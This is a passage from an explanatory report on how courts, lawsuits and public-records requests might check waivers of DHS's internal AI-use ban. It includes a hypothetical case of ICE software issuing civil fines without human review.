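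Courts still apply the principle that agencies must follow their own rules. In a decision reported in July 2026, the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an order requiring two intelligence agencies to follow their own termination rules before firing 19 officers, according to RadarOnline's *Trump Administration Suffers Major Court Blow* (2026). The officers relied on regulations that gave them specific rights, such as an internal appeal.

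The principle applies less certainly to an internal directive. In *Morton v. Ruiz* (1974), the Supreme Court held that when individual rights are at stake, an agency must follow its own procedures even if they are stricter than the law requires. But in *United States v. Caceres* (1979), the Court let prosecutors use conversations that a tax agent had recorded without the approval that internal rules required. Someone whom ICE arrested solely because of a face match would cite *Ruiz* to argue that DHS had to follow its directive, and DHS would cite *Caceres* in response.

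A waiver would greatly strengthen the department's position. The directive forbids such an arrest but lets the chief AI officer lift the ban, so DHS could say it had followed the directive exactly. The arrested person could still argue that the officer had skipped a condition, such as recording the reasons for the waiver. That claim might succeed, but the officer could then record the reasons and grant the waiver again.

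### Other obstacles to a lawsuit

Internal policies usually give outsiders no right to sue. Agencies write them to manage staff and often include a disclaimer. For example, the AI policy of CSOSA, a small federal agency that supervises offenders in Washington, states that its contents "do not have the force and effect of law" (*Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2025). A disclaimer does not settle every case, but it weakens the argument that the agency meant to bind itself.

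The Administrative Procedure Act lets people challenge final agency decisions that harm them. But a judge needs some standard for assessing the decision, and the DHS clause has no reported test, which also makes a waiver hard to challenge.

The person suing must also show an injury. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers and activists who feared surveillance could not sue because they had not shown that the government was about to intercept their communications. Someone on ICE's monitoring list would have the same difficulty if ICE never told them. A person whom DHS has arrested, fined or denied a benefit has an obvious injury, but may not know that AI or a waiver was involved.

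Claims based on the Constitution or a statute avoid many of these problems, because a waiver cannot change either. On 22 June 2026, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled against DHS in a case about SAVE, a system for checking immigration status and citizenship. Privacy groups and the League of Women Voters had sued under privacy and administrative law, so they did not need to show that DHS had broken an internal AI policy. DHS then disabled bulk searches and searches by Social Security number, according to Straight Arrow News' *A federal tool to catch unauthorized immigrants is caught in a judicial tug-of-war*.

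Statutes can also limit decisions that look like internal management. In September 2026, Judge Susan Illston ruled that DHS acted unlawfully by directing FEMA to plan for a 50% staffing cut, because Congress had protected FEMA's independence after Hurricane Katrina (Los Angeles Times' *Federal judge rules Trump administration plan for 50% FEMA staffing cuts was unlawful* (2026)). No comparable statute protects the directive's list of prohibited uses.

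Judges may now examine the department's reasons for a waiver more closely, and a judge who doubted them might ask for evidence. Courts traditionally presume that officials have acted properly unless someone shows otherwise. Goodman, Watt and Morganstein-Foley (2026), in *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (5th edition)*, document cases in which courts have stopped applying this presumption to the current administration. Even if a judge ruled against a waiver, ICE might not comply. Hendrix reported that in January 2026 a federal judge in Minnesota listed 96 court orders that ICE had violated in 74 cases.

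### Public records requests

Anyone can use the Freedom of Information Act to request copies of waivers without showing an injury. A requester does not need to know that a waiver exists, and could ask for every waiver DHS has granted since September 2026.

DHS could withhold classified information, details of some law enforcement techniques, and internal discussions that came before a decision. The exemption for internal discussions should not cover a signed waiver, because the waiver is the decision. The act also requires agencies to publish some policies and staff instructions that affect the public, even if no one requests them. That requirement might apply to a waiver covering a whole program, though DHS could argue that the waiver was only a decision about one system.

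The department might also refuse to say whether a waiver exists. In October 2026 its Privacy Office told a reporter that it could "neither confirm nor deny" having certain records on aircraft purchases, because an answer might interfere with enforcement proceedings (De La Garza, 2026, *Criminal probe hits Kristi Noem’s last-minute DHS purchases*). A requester can appeal and then sue, but this takes time. Wilkinson reported that the documents on ICE's monitoring contract with CACI became public only in September 2026, six years after the award.

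### One waiver from signature to disclosure

Suppose ICE wants software to decide whom to fine for ignoring a deportation order and issue the fines without an officer reading the files. The directive forbids civil penalties based solely on AI output, so ICE asks for a waiver. ICE keeps all of OMB's safeguards, has supervisors check a sample of the fines, and offers human review to anyone who appeals.

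| Stage | What happens | Must anyone outside DHS learn of the waiver? |
|---|---|---|
| Request | ICE asks the chief AI officer to lift the ban | No |
| Signature | The officer consults relevant officials, records the reasons and signs | No duty reported |
| 30 days later | OMB's deadline for reporting waived safeguards passes | No, because ICE kept the safeguards |
| First fines | People receive notices explaining why they owe money | No known duty to mention the waiver |
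| AI inventory update | ICE lists the software and its safeguards | No known duty, though the entry may hint at the practice |
| Internal complaint | The civil rights office asks ICE about the fines | No |
| Audit | The inspector general or GAO asks for the waiver | Yes, the auditors, unless DHS lawfully blocks access |
| Congressional subpoena | A committee demands all waivers | Yes, the committee, unless DHS successfully contests it |
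| Records request | A reporter asks for all waivers | Yes, unless an exemption applies |
| Lawsuit | A person challenges a fine and asks for the records behind it | Only if the judge requires it or DHS relies on the waiver |

Nothing in the first six stages would force a disclosure, and the software could issue thousands of fines during those stages. Every later stage depends on an outsider asking the right question.

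The software might mistakenly fine a woman who had left the country on time and later returned lawfully. Her lawyer would ask which officer had reviewed the file, learn that nobody had, and argue that the fine violated due process. DHS might then produce the waiver to show that ICE had followed department policy. Or it could cancel the fine, which might end the case before anyone outside the department saw the waiver.
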